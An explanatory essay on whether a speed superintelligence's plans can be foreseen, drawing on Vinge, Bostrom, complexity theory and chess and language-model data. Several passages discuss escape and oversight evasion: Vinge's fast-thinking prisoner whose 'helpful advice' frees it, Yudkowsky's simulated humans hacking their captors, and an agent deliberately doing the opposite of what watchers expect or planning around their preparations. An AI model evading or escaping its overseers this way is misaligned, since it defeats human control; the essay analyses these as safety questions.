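# Speed superintelligence and whether faster thought makes plans harder to foresee

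## What is a speed superintelligence, and what would it mean to foresee its plans?

A speed superintelligence is a mind that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, along with two other kinds of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces the definitions. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

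Writers on AI safety often claim that people could not foresee a superintelligence's plans. The usual argument relies on the superintelligence being cleverer than people, so it doesn't obviously apply to one that is only faster. Speed can also cause a different problem, where people foresee what is coming but can't act in time.

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description of an emulation that runs at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, reading a book in a few seconds and writing a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are roughly right. A reading-time calculator estimates that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*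 takes 5 hours and 45 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, or about two seconds at ten thousand times that speed. A four-hour afternoon at the same speedup is equivalent to about four and a half years of unbroken thought, and an eight-hour day at a million times the speed is equivalent to about 900 years.

The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup while you think at ten thousand times the normal speed. You would watch the cup fall for several hours (closer to one, if it falls from table height), see your friend slowly react, and still have time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. But you couldn't speed up the cup's fall or the delivery of the new one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, mentions two partial remedies: the mind could be very tiny, or it could be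 virtual and deal mostly with other virtual things.

### The speed ratio

The speed ratio, *k*, is the number of hours of human-equivalent thinking that a system does in one hour of clock time. At *k* = 1,000, the system does 1,000 hours of thinking in one clock hour, which would take a person who never slept about six weeks, or 25 ordinary working weeks. While a supervisor sleeps for eight hours, the system does eleven months of nonstop thinking.

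These are hours of serial thinking, in which each step needs the result of the one before, and extra thinkers don't supply them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of one person at ten times the normal speed, who finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. A group has to split up the task and spend effort on communication. So a fast mind can generally do a crowd's work by taking the jobs one after another, but the reverse isn't always true. The best argument for the crowd is that its members have different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also vary its approach as it goes.

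Real systems would probably think faster than humans and also run as many copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AIs that run much faster than brains, and in parallel, spending the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that is five years old. A single mind would need *k* = 200,000 to do this. A thousand copies that somehow pooled what they learned would need only *k* = 200 each, but an opponent made up of such copies would have far less time than the single mind to follow any one line of thought to its end.

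*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) distinguishes speed from intelligence using an idea from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Speed increases what a mind can do with the abilities it already has, and a dog has none for chess. On this view, processor speed alone cannot replace the years of experience and training on which human intelligence also depends.

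That settles less than it might seem to, because people usually judge a mind by what it does in a given time. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers three cases. If an agent and its environment speed up by the same factor, only the pace of their interaction changes. If only the environment speeds up, the agent's decisions become better informed but less reasoned, since more happens per thought. If only the agent speeds up, its decisions improve because it can reason more about each event. Many AI algorithms are "anytime" algorithms, which can give an answer whenever they are stopped and a better one if they run longer. On a faster machine with the same deadline, such an algorithm gives better answers, and researchers can use chess programs to measure how much better. An observer who sees only the answers and the deadline can't tell whether the system has become faster or cleverer.

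We can test whether speed alone explains a plan by asking if a capable person could have reached it given enough time. If not, the system has some advantage other than speed. A pure speed superintelligence might not remain one for long, though. Bostrom distinguishes what each form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly, and holds that all three forms have the same indirect reach because each could eventually produce the others.

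### Vinge's principle

The standard reason for thinking that people can't foresee a superintelligence's plans goes back to a rejected story that Vinge tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states the general principle that people can't predict exactly what an agent smarter than themselves will do, because if they could, they would be that smart themselves.

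In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so building it meant giving up the ability to predict its exact moves.

Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win, and they could be more confident about how the game would end than about any particular move along the way. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure which actions a smarter agent will take while being fairly sure of the outcome.

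A thought experiment shows that this is more than ordinary ignorance about the moves combined with optimism. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves you write down a probability for every legal option. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each one 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the probabilities you wrote down. In any given position, your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, yet you expect to lose the game to Deep Blue and have decent hopes of beating RandomBlue.

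The two also call for opposite reactions to a surprise. When RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, the draw has probably landed on something bad, and you expect to win sooner. When Deep Blue does it, you should expect to do worse than you had thought. Deep Blue picks a move *z* only if its own estimate of the value of *z* is higher than its estimate for every alternative, including the move *x* that you had favoured:

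*EU*(*z*) > *EU*(*y*) for every legal move *y* other than *z*

So the surprise is evidence that *z* is better than it looked to you. This works only because you can't calculate the whole game. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out the probability of each outcome from the probabilities of single moves, so it would have no separate beliefs about the outcome.

The principle rules out exact prediction but leaves room for rough prediction. It fails in simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where nobody plays at a superhuman level because people already know the best play.

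Vinge's principle concerns agents that are smarter than the person predicting them. It argues that if you could predict such an agent, you would be as smart as it is, which it treats as absurd. That conclusion isn't absurd if the agent is only faster, because a human mind is by definition capable of every thought a speed superintelligence has, though the human may lack the time to have them. Vinge's principle alone therefore doesn't establish that a faster mind's plans are unforeseeable.

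### What there is to foresee

"Foreseeing a plan" can mean knowing what kind of plan is coming, knowing the particular plan, or knowing the next move and when it will come. Even in ordinary work, someone can know the kind of plan without knowing the rest. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, on a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, describes how the business-school professor Ethan Mollick had the model build a researched map of travel times. Anyone could have predicted the kind of plan: collect timetables and road speeds, calculate journeys, and draw the map. The particular plan was harder to guess. The model started cheaper sub-agents (other AI systems that it directed), had them gather data on more than 2,200 flight routes along with train schedules and road speeds from academic papers, and set other agents to testing the code in parallel. At the level of single moves,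 Mollick could follow few of the hundreds of small decisions involved.

Even so, the map was what Mollick had asked for, which makes this a harmless case of Vingean uncertainty. How much foresight a person needs depends on what the forecast is for. Knowing the kind of plan is enough to forbid it in advance or to secure the right access point. Blocking a plan that is already running requires knowing its next move and when it will happen.

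Speed could make this harder in two ways. The novelty effect is the unpredictability that comes from plans people would not have thought of. The reaction effect is the difficulty that comes from people being unable to respond in time, even if the plan is familiar. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a catalogue of the abilities that could make an AI dangerous, lists a similar concept for each effect in separate entries.

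A concept related to the novelty effect is "cognitive uncontainability", which means that people can't search through all of an agent's options, so the agent can do things they didn't think of. In a strong version, they wouldn't recognise the plan as a solution even if they saw it. Arbital's example is someone from the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a 21st-century air conditioner. That person could study the blueprint for a year and still not expect the machine to produce cold air.

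The other entry is a stub that reads "speed surpassing human reaction times in some interesting domain", followed by the words "socially, organizationally, individually, materially". Those four words are useful because nerves and muscles are often the smallest part of reaction time, which here means the clock time needed to detect an action, decide on a response and carry it out. An office that has to hold a meeting before it can switch something off, for example, may have a reaction time of days.

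Bostrom's teacup is a nearly pure case of the reaction effect. The friend knows what is happening and how it will end, and the cup still breaks. A cup has no plans, but an agent at *k* = 1,000 facing people with a reaction time of one day has nearly three years of thinking time before they respond, and it can use some of that time to find a move they haven't considered. So a slow reaction can leave room for novelty too, although the two effects are different and one can be large where the other is small.

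### How fast AI systems think and act today

Language models write in tokens, fragments that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. *GPT-6 Astra*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists that OpenAI model at 45 to 49 tokens a second as of late November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 69 in Artificial Analysis' September figures. Its successor, Fable 5.2, is up to 30% faster, according to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Customers can pay double to multiply that speed by 2.5.

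Specialised set-ups are much faster. Er (2026), writing for the chipmaker Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, says that an older OpenAI model runs at up to 750 tokens a second on the company's hardware. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that a Chinese model reached 848 tokens a second in a single session, up from 596 on the same rack of Nvidia chips about a month earlier. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, puts GPT-6 Astra's fast mode at up to eight times the standard speed.

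People read at around 250 words a minute and talk at something like 150. Thinking has no settled rate in words, since people do a good deal of it without any. Converted to words, the comparison looks like this:

| | Tokens per second | Words per minute (approx.) | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person talking | – | 150 | 0.6 |
| Person reading | – | 250 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 45–49 | 2,000–2,200 | 8–9 |
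| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | 3,100 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 135 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one session | 848 | 38,000 | 150 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* includes the wait before the first token in the time, and a vendor's "up to" figure may well leave it out.

Even the highest of these multiples is tiny compared with the ones people derive from hardware. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) notes that microprocessors operate a million to a billion times faster than neurons, and takes a million as the conservative guess for how much faster AIs could think, all else being equal. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand transistor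 operations to match each neural one, the machine would be ahead by a factor of ten thousand or more. But all else isn't equal, because a large model carries out an enormous number of operations for every token it writes, so the speed of its parts is a poor guide to its overall speed.

The table shouldn't be read as a list of values of *k* either, because the same output speed can go with very different amounts of thought. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which determine how long it works on a problem, and its output speed is practically the same at all of them. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' set of tests, moving from the lowest setting to the highest increases its time per task from 3.1 to 19.2 minutes, the number of tokens it writes about fivefold, and its score from 43 to 57. The amount of thought per token also varies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*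 describes the newer models as giving better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. The most capable models also aren't the quickest to finish. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* and takes 41.5 minutes per task at its highest setting, compared with 14.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Waiting also limits how fast an AI agent can work. The agent plans, acts, checks the result and tries again. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* explains that the delays add up because each call to the model has to wait until the previous one has finished. Some of the delay comes from outside the model, since web pages load and test programs run at their own pace. Suppose a task's time divides evenly between writing text and waiting for tools. If the model then writes eight times faster, the task takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56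 of its previous time, a speed-up of 1.8 rather than 8. Agents can still be slow at operating an ordinary computer. In OpenAI's simulations on the test suite OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A better estimate of *k* divides the time a capable person needs for a task by the time the system needs to do it equally well. If a person takes eight hours to do a task that a model finishes in 19 minutes, *k* is about 25 for that task. It will be far higher for drafting a long document, but may not be much above one for clicking through an unfamiliar website.

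The division makes sense only for tasks that a person could finish, and the leading systems have started to go beyond those. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. A physicist with a few more years might have solved them too, in which case the model's advantage was speed, but there is no easy way to tell. Today's best models write faster than people, draw on knowledge of more fields than any one person has, can run as many copies at once, and are plainly better on some problems. When a model does something its users didn't expect, they can't tell from the surprise alone which of these differences was responsible. Mollick may have lost track of the map because the decisions came too fast, because too many agents were making them, or because the model drew on knowledge of flight data that Mollick lacked. Isolating the effect of speed requires cases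 in which nothing else differs.

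## Can a slower mind predict a faster one that is no cleverer?

Vinge's principle leaves open whether people can foresee the plans of an agent that is only faster than they are. There is a simple argument that they can. Given enough time, a human could have devised any plan that a speed superintelligence devises, so speed alone does not produce plans beyond human ability.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a version of this argument from equal quality in *The Singularity Is Far*. Aaronson doubts that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Above a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, though some do it slowly. If minds work the same way, someone who thought ten thousand times faster than us would be impressive, but we could still understand what they did by replaying it in "extreme slow motion".

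The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel. He holds that the brain is a general-purpose computer, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory, and people can add to both. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, he argues, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that adding to a brain would be so easy.

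Aaronson and Deutsch try to show that no mind is beyond human understanding, which is more than the argument needs. Commenters in the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reply that finite memory and speed limit which theories a person can entertain at all. One adds that a kindergarten child could carry out every step of a Boolean logic problem without understanding why. These objections have less force when the faster mind is a speed superintelligence, which by definition has no concepts that require a better brain. The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the slower mind is "given the time" to follow the faster one.

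### Doing the same thinking in less time

People can work through a faster mind's plan at their own speed only after it has happened. To foresee the plan, they may have to do the same thinking as the planner and finish before the planner does.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) opens with a remark by Alan Turing, who thought that people wrongly expect machines never to surprise them because they assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns it. The essay also shows that a task can be possible given enough time and still be impossible in practice. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel asked how hard it is to find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. Anyone can do it by writing out every string of that length and checking each one. But with binary symbols and *n* = 1,000 there are 2^1000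 strings, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before a computer got through them. All of those proofs are within human reach in the sense used in the argument from equal quality, since a person could find them given enough time.

The same arithmetic limits the fast mind. Each extra symbol doubles the search, so a mind 1,000 times as fast as a person (about 2^10) can search strings only ten symbols longer in the same clock time. Speed hardly helps where brute search is the only method, but it helps far more with problems that a person could solve in a few years of work.

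A plan that needs 10,000 hours of thought would take one person about five years of full-time work. A system at *k* = 1,000 finishes it in ten clock hours. A forecaster who starts at the same time has by then done ten hours of thinking, a thousandth of the total. A thousand forecasters have done 10,000 hours between them, so they can match the system if the work divides perfectly, but not if it is serial, because each step then needs the result of the one before.

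Most work is a mixture. If a share *s* of it is serial and the rest divides evenly among *N* people, the clock time they need is

*t* = 10,000 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) hours

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much adding processors can speed up a program. The table assumes that the forecasters never sleep and lose no time talking to each other. The system takes ten hours in every row.

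| Serial share of the work | 1,000 forecasters | 100,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| 0.1% | 20 hours | 10.1 hours |
| 1% | 110 hours | 100 hours |
| 10% | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| All | 14 months | 14 months |

Adding people soon stops helping. No number of them can keep up unless the serial share is below 1/*k*, which here is one part in a thousand. That condition is hard to meet, and it gets harder as the system gets faster.

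Forecasters can save some time by starting later steps before the earlier ones are finished. If each step has two possible results, one person can work on the first step while two others work on the second, one for each result, and four more work on the third. Ten steps then take only as long as one, but they need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 people. So about a thousand people can make the forecast ten times faster, which is far short of the thousandfold speedup they needed.

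Some parts of real planning are more serial than others. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes Bostrom's view that groups excel when people can pursue the parts of a problem in parallel and verify the solutions independently. Searching a large building for an unlocked door can be divided this way, as can searching a thousand computer programs for known flaws. Working out what to do once inside can be divided less easily, because it depends on which door was open and what lay behind it. If a plan starts with a wide search and continues with a long chain of dependent steps, forecasters would have a decent chance of guessing how it begins but a poor chance of guessing how it ends.

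Forecasting is also harder than planning in one respect unrelated to speed. A planner needs only one plan that works, but if there are fifty, even a forecaster who has found them all still has to guess which one the planner will choose.

Deutsch would reply that the forecasters should speed themselves up. That might work eventually, but it doesn't help people who have ten hours and think at ordinary human speed. They could ask another fast system for the forecast, but then they would have to trust its answer or spend time checking it.

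### Are there always shortcuts?

The example assumes that forecasters have to do all 10,000 hours of thinking, but they might be able to get the answer in fifty. The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in the theory of computing, implies that some computations have no such shortcut. For almost any limit on running time, there are problems that a computer can solve within that limit but not in much less. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about *n*³ steps, where *n* is the length of the input, that no program can solve in *n*² steps. The gap can be much wider. *Computational Complexity Theory*, an article in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, notes that computers can solve some problems in exponential time (such as 2^*n* steps) that they provably can't solve in polynomial time (such as *n*² or *n*³ steps).

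The proof itself involves a failed prediction:

1. Write a program D that takes the text of another program as its input.
2. D runs that program on the program's own text for a fixed number of steps. If the program answers yes, D answers no, and if it answers no, D answers yes. If it hasn't answered when the steps run out, D just answers no.
3. Suppose somebody claims to have a much quicker program, Q, that always gives the same answer as D.
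4. Give D the text of Q. Because Q is quick, it answers before the steps run out, and D then gives the opposite answer.

So Q gets at least one input wrong, whoever wrote it and however clever they were.

A predictor might still foresee what a mind will do without thinking for as long as that mind does, because the theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that a quick predictor fails on some inputs, but the predictor might be right about nearly all the inputs that anyone cares about. Unlike D, which exists only to contradict its predictors, a plan for moving money or getting into a building has a purpose that a forecaster can reason from.

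The theorem also concerns problems with infinitely many possible inputs. For any single question, there is a very quick program that just prints the right answer. A plan is one answer to one question, and someone who has seen a similar case may already know that answer. The theorem doesn't show whether the planner used its time well. A system might spend 10,000 hours on something that a person with a better method could settle in an afternoon.

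The proof is a better guide in one situation, when an agent wants to be unpredictable. Such an agent can behave like D by working out what its watchers expect and then doing something else. A faster agent is well placed to do this because it has time to think through everything its watchers could have thought of, and they don't have time to do the same to it.

### Ideas that no human has had

So far the problem has been that forecasters run out of time. Another objection is that very long thinking might lead to ideas no human has ever had. The plan would then be new to people, as well as arriving before they had time to predict it.

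Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* is about what a civilisation could do with that much time. The stars begin to flicker in a binary code, one bit a second. After a month and a half people have received about four million bits, which form a single picture of another universe. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the third, physicists have worked out a good part of that universe's physics. The senders are slow, not very bright aliens who are running humanity as a simulation. Over the following aeons people study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide an internet connection, break into their computers and get one of them to mix some vials that arrive in the post, producing tiny machines that people control. All this takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything.

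Those figures imply a speed ratio of about 60 billion. But Yudkowsky also gives the humans several other advantages. Their average IQ is 140 and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein, an assumption that the 2024 film version, *That Alien Message: The Animation*, keeps. They work as a whole civilisation and stick to one project for longer than there have been land animals on Earth. The aliens' best scientists might be on the level of human undergraduates. Yudkowsky ends by saying that the humans were smarter than the aliens and also thought faster, so we can't learn from the story what speed alone would have done.

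It also isn't obvious that the aliens lost because the plan was too original. Before sending the first picture, a cautious alien could have listed the main steps: persuading a guard, getting online, breaking into computers and ordering dangerous materials by post. The aliens had no such list because they badly underestimated whom they were dealing with. They could hardly have guessed the details, though, such as which arguments would persuade them.

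Vinge (1993) is more sceptical about speed in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the source of the fast dog example. He calls a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He clearly expects not, though he adds that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

The dog example assumes that a mind's structure limits the ideas it can have and that the structure stays fixed. It also leaves out how people build on earlier thinking. Unlike a dog, a person could write down what they learned in their first century and start from there in their second. They could also build instruments or even attempt the rewiring. So the example doesn't show that a human mind would run out of new ideas after a few decades, or a few thousand years.

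Vinge and Yudkowsky can therefore both be right. Some insights may be beyond any amount of human thinking, and an enormous number of others may be within human reach but not yet found. Arbital's 11th-century observer had much the same kind of brain as the engineers who designed the air conditioner, but the engineers had about nine more centuries of accumulated work to draw on. At *k* = 1,000, nine centuries of subjective time pass in less than eleven months.

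This is the best reason for rejecting the claim that speed adds no novelty. A plan can be within human reach and still be unlike anything the people watching have thought of. The comparison calls for some caution, though, because those nine centuries included countless experiments by many people. A reader commenting under *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that even a superintelligent drug developer would have to wait years to see a drug's long-term effects on patients. Long thinking by itself should produce the most new ideas in subjects such as mathematics and software, where thinking and computing are most of the work, and fewer in subjects where each step needs new evidence that takes time to gather.

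Vinge doesn't treat the dog example as evidence that weak superhumanity is safe. In the same passage he describes a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. He has little doubt that after some years of thought the prisoner would find "helpful advice" that also happened to set the prisoner free. Each of those years lasts about half a minute for the jailers. Jailers who had read the passage would expect this kind of plan but still wouldn't know which piece of advice to refuse.

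### How forecasters can get by with less thinking

Forecasters can start before the planner does. A person who works on a problem full time for five years before the system starts has already done the 10,000 hours. But if the forecaster is *L* hours of thinking ahead and both then work without stopping, the system catches up after *L*/(*k* − 1) clock hours. With *L* = 10,000 and *k* = 1,000, that is just over ten hours.

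A head start is worth more when people turn it into something they can use without further thought. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee reacts about as fast as anyone else would, but the company needs no new thinking at that moment because it spent months or years setting up procedures and putting someone there who was ready to respond. The preparation has to address the right question, and it loses much of its value if the fast system can read the results and plan around them.

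People can also recognise plans that they have seen before. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes the psychologist Gary Klein's research on how experts make decisions. An experienced firefighter who recognises a typical garage fire knows what to watch for and what will probably happen next, without reasoning it out from the beginning. A forecaster who recognises a fast agent's opening moves in this way can use years of other people's thinking without repeating it. But Klein and Daniel Kahneman agree that such intuitions deserve trust only in fields with stable patterns, where people have had long practice and quick, clear feedback. That includes firefighting but not long-range political forecasting. Nobody has had any practice with a speed superintelligence, so recognition should work best when the system uses ordinary methods against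 ordinary targets.

It often helps to predict the goal rather than the moves, as Deep Blue's programmers did. Many different plans for reaching a goal need the same few things. Whatever plan the humans in Yudkowsky's story had come up with, they couldn't have done much until the aliens connected them to something. An alien who understood only that the humans might want to get out could have predicted, without half a billion years of thought, that they would ask for a connection.

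When it is enough to forecast the kind of plan, people can do so reasonably well. Sotala discusses Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest with questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before a certain date. The best participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, although they had no special expertise in most of the subjects. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. They did this without reconstructing the North Korean government's deliberations. One of their main techniques was to ask what would have to happen for the answer to be yes, and what would have to happen for it to be no.

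Those forecasts were about people and governments that think at human speed, and it isn't clear how well they would carry over to a faster system. If forecasts go out of date mainly because the outside world changes, they would still be good for 300 days. If they go out of date because the planner has had time to think of something better, they might be good for only about seven hours against a system at *k* = 1,000.

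Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how often extra thinking changes a plan. A forecaster with ten hours can predict a system that would choose the same plan after ten hours of thought as after ten thousand. Only measurement can settle how common this is, and researchers can measure it in chess programs by giving the same program more time and counting how often it chooses a different move.

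## How much does extra thinking time change what the same mind chooses?

Giving a chess program more time amounts to making the same mind faster. Its knowledge and method stay the same, so any change in its choice of move comes from the extra thinking. A copy with less time can stand in for the slow forecaster, and its move serves as a forecast of what the copy with more time will play.

A traditional chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on down to a set depth. It scores the position at the end of each line on factors such as the remaining pieces and king safety, then works backwards to find the move that leaves it best off if both sides play well. Programmers measure depth in plies, which are single moves by one player, so a 14-ply search covers seven moves by each side. The program searches to one ply, then starts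 again and searches to two, then three. After each round it has a best move that it would play if its time ran out, so one long search leaves a record of what every slower copy of the program would have chosen.

### How often a deeper search finds a new move

Hyatt and Newborn made such records in 1997 with Hyatt's program Crafty. Ernst Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with DarkThought, searching 343 positions to 14 plies. In both programs, each extra ply between 11 and 14 produced a new best move in about 16% of searches.

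As a program searches deeper, it often alternates between two or three moves with almost the same score, so a new best move isn't always a new idea. Heinz therefore separately counted what he called "fresh ideas", moves that had not come out best at any earlier depth. On average, these made up 30 to 50% of the new best moves. In 107 middlegame positions, going from 13 to 14 plies changed DarkThought's choice 16 times. In eight of those cases it went back to the move it had chosen at 12 plies, and in only four was the move fresh.

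Multiplying the two rates gives about 5 to 8% of positions (16% × 30% ≈ 5% and 16% × 50% = 8%) in which one extra ply leads the program to choose a move it had never preferred before. That is two to three moves in a 40-move game.

Heinz saw no clear sign that changes of best move became rarer with depth, although DarkThought's rate dropped to 13.7% at the last ply. But 343 positions are too few to tell, because if the true rate is 16%, chance alone will typically shift the measured rate by about two percentage points. Steenhuisen (2005) used Crafty to search to 20 plies and also searched 4,500 opening positions to 18, a sample large enough to reduce that error to about half a point. The chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and fell faster in positions closer to the end of the game.

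At high speed ratios, that decline matters a lot to how useful the slow copy's forecast is. In one test from the starting position, version 9 of the chess program Stockfish had examined about 293,000 positions when it completed 14 plies. With a thousand times as many, it would have got past 31 plies, so a speed ratio of 1,000 was worth about 17 extra plies. If the rate of 5 to 8% held for all 17, the program would make roughly one fresh choice per position, and the slow copy's forecast would be nearly worthless. If the rate fell by a fifth with every ply, the total would be only 0.2 to 0.4. These estimates are rough, since they combine figures from different programs and the one-fifth is an assumption.

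There are other reasons to be careful with the "two to three moves". The program considers every legal move from the first ply, so a fresh move may have been its second choice all along, and switching to it may gain almost nothing. The time an extra ply takes also varies, since newer programs search far fewer positions to complete one. The figure also counts single moves, while a plan is a sequence of them. Once the fast copy makes a move that the slow copy didn't expect, the rest of the slow copy's forecast no longer applies.

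### What the extra time is worth

A different move hurts the opponent only if it is a better move. In 2021, computer-chess testers had two leading programs, Stockfish 14 and Komodo Dragon 2.5, each play against a copy of itself. One copy had about a second per move and the other had more time. The table shows the share of points won by the copy with more time, counting a draw as half a point.

| Time advantage | Stockfish 14 | Komodo Dragon 2.5 |
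|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55.4% | 57.4% |
| 4 times | 59.9% | 64.1% |
| 8 times | 62.5% | 70.7% |
| 16 times | 66.8% | 74.4% |

When one copy of Stockfish had twice as much time as the other, 84% of the games were draws. The copy with more time won about 13% and lost two or three percent. Someone who had no idea which moves it would play could still have predicted the result quite well.

Each further doubling of thinking time tends to help less. The chess program Komodo scored 57.4% with two seconds a move against one, but only 53.4% with sixteen against eight. Weaker programs gain more from the same advantage. Fruit 2.1, an older program, scored 67.3% with double the time, and gained nearly as much from going from eight seconds to sixteen. The top programs probably gain less because they already play close to perfectly, so extra thought has few mistakes left to remove. Most real problems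 leave more room for improvement, so the weaker programs' results may be a better guide to them.

In newer tests, Stockfish 14 needs roughly six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in games with about ten seconds a side. With a minute a side, it needs 16 times as long. Speed can make up for worse methods here, but the speedup needed grows when both players have more time to think.

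The work of choosing a chess move is also unusually easy to divide among processors. In an older test, one processor given eight times the normal thinking time scored 77.8% against one given the normal time, while eight processors working in parallel for the normal time scored 73.7%. Many slow copies can therefore almost match a single fast one if they share their results at electronic speed, which human forecasters can't do.

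### Whether deeper search looks stranger to people

Chess data can also show how well a slow copy predicts a fast one across a bigger gap in depth, and whether the fast one's moves would surprise a person. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) limited Stockfish to various depths and had it choose moves in positions from human games on the website Lichess. They compared its choices at different depths with each other and with the moves people played. The last column of the table is for players rated about 1900, well above the site's average of 1525.

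| Stockfish's depth in plies | Same move as at depth 15 | Same move as the human player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 39.1% |
| 5 | 47% | 35.4% |
| 9 | 63% | 39.8% |
| 11 | 69% | 40.6% |
| 15 | – | 41.1% |

A copy that searches 11 plies correctly predicts the 15-ply copy's move about 69% of the time. If its errors are independent, it correctly predicts a whole plan of five moves only about 16% of the time (0.69^5).

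Searching four plies deeper hardly helps the weakest forecaster, which improves from 45% at depth 1 to 47% at depth 5. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's neural network Maia can do about as well without looking ahead at all. It learns from human games, and the version that learned from 1900-rated players chose the same move as Stockfish at depth 15 in 46% of positions. A forecaster that knows from experience what good play looks like can apparently do about as well as a copy of the fast mind that has far too little time to think.

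The last column shows that Stockfish matched human moves more often at depth 15 than at depth 5, which is evidence that more thinking does not always take a mind further from what people would do. Depths 11, 13 and 15 matched human moves about equally often, although they differ a good deal in strength. A strong version of Stockfish was the best one for predicting almost every player, even weak players. A likely reason is that good moves are easier to predict. The programs matched people more often when the human move was good, and when one move was clearly better than the rest. Thinking longer removes mistakes, and a program's mistakes may look odder to people than its good moves do.

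Even at depth 15, Stockfish chose a different move from the human player in most positions, and these players had only a few minutes for a whole game. We can also infer little from these results about much deeper searches. But they show that a move that the slow copy didn't choose can still be quite ordinary to a person.

Thinking harder was also a poor way to predict people. Maia's best versions matched over half of the human moves, but accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search. Learning people's habits worked better. The same approach might help forecast a fast system, if people had a large record of its past choices in similar situations.

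### Longer thinking in language models

Unlike chess programs, reasoning models (language models that write out their thinking before they answer) sometimes do worse when they think for longer.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested prompting mid-sized models to "Wait & think" before answering. With more thinking, accuracy rose at first and then fell. Much of the early gain came from more varied answers, which included the right one more often, rather than from better reasoning. This variety makes forecasting harder, because even an identical copy given the same amount of time becomes less likely to reach the same answer. Splitting the same thinking budget across several separate attempts and taking a majority vote gave steadier gains.

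*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) follows individual problems and records "flip events", where a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. It also found that extra thinking helped less as the budget grew, and that this decline began sooner in some models than in others. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes this harmful overthinking from verbose overthinking, in which the model keeps writing after it has found the answer but doesn't change it. A slow copy that stops once it finds the answer will correctly predict a verbose model's final answer, but it will be wrong about a model that goes on to abandon that answer.

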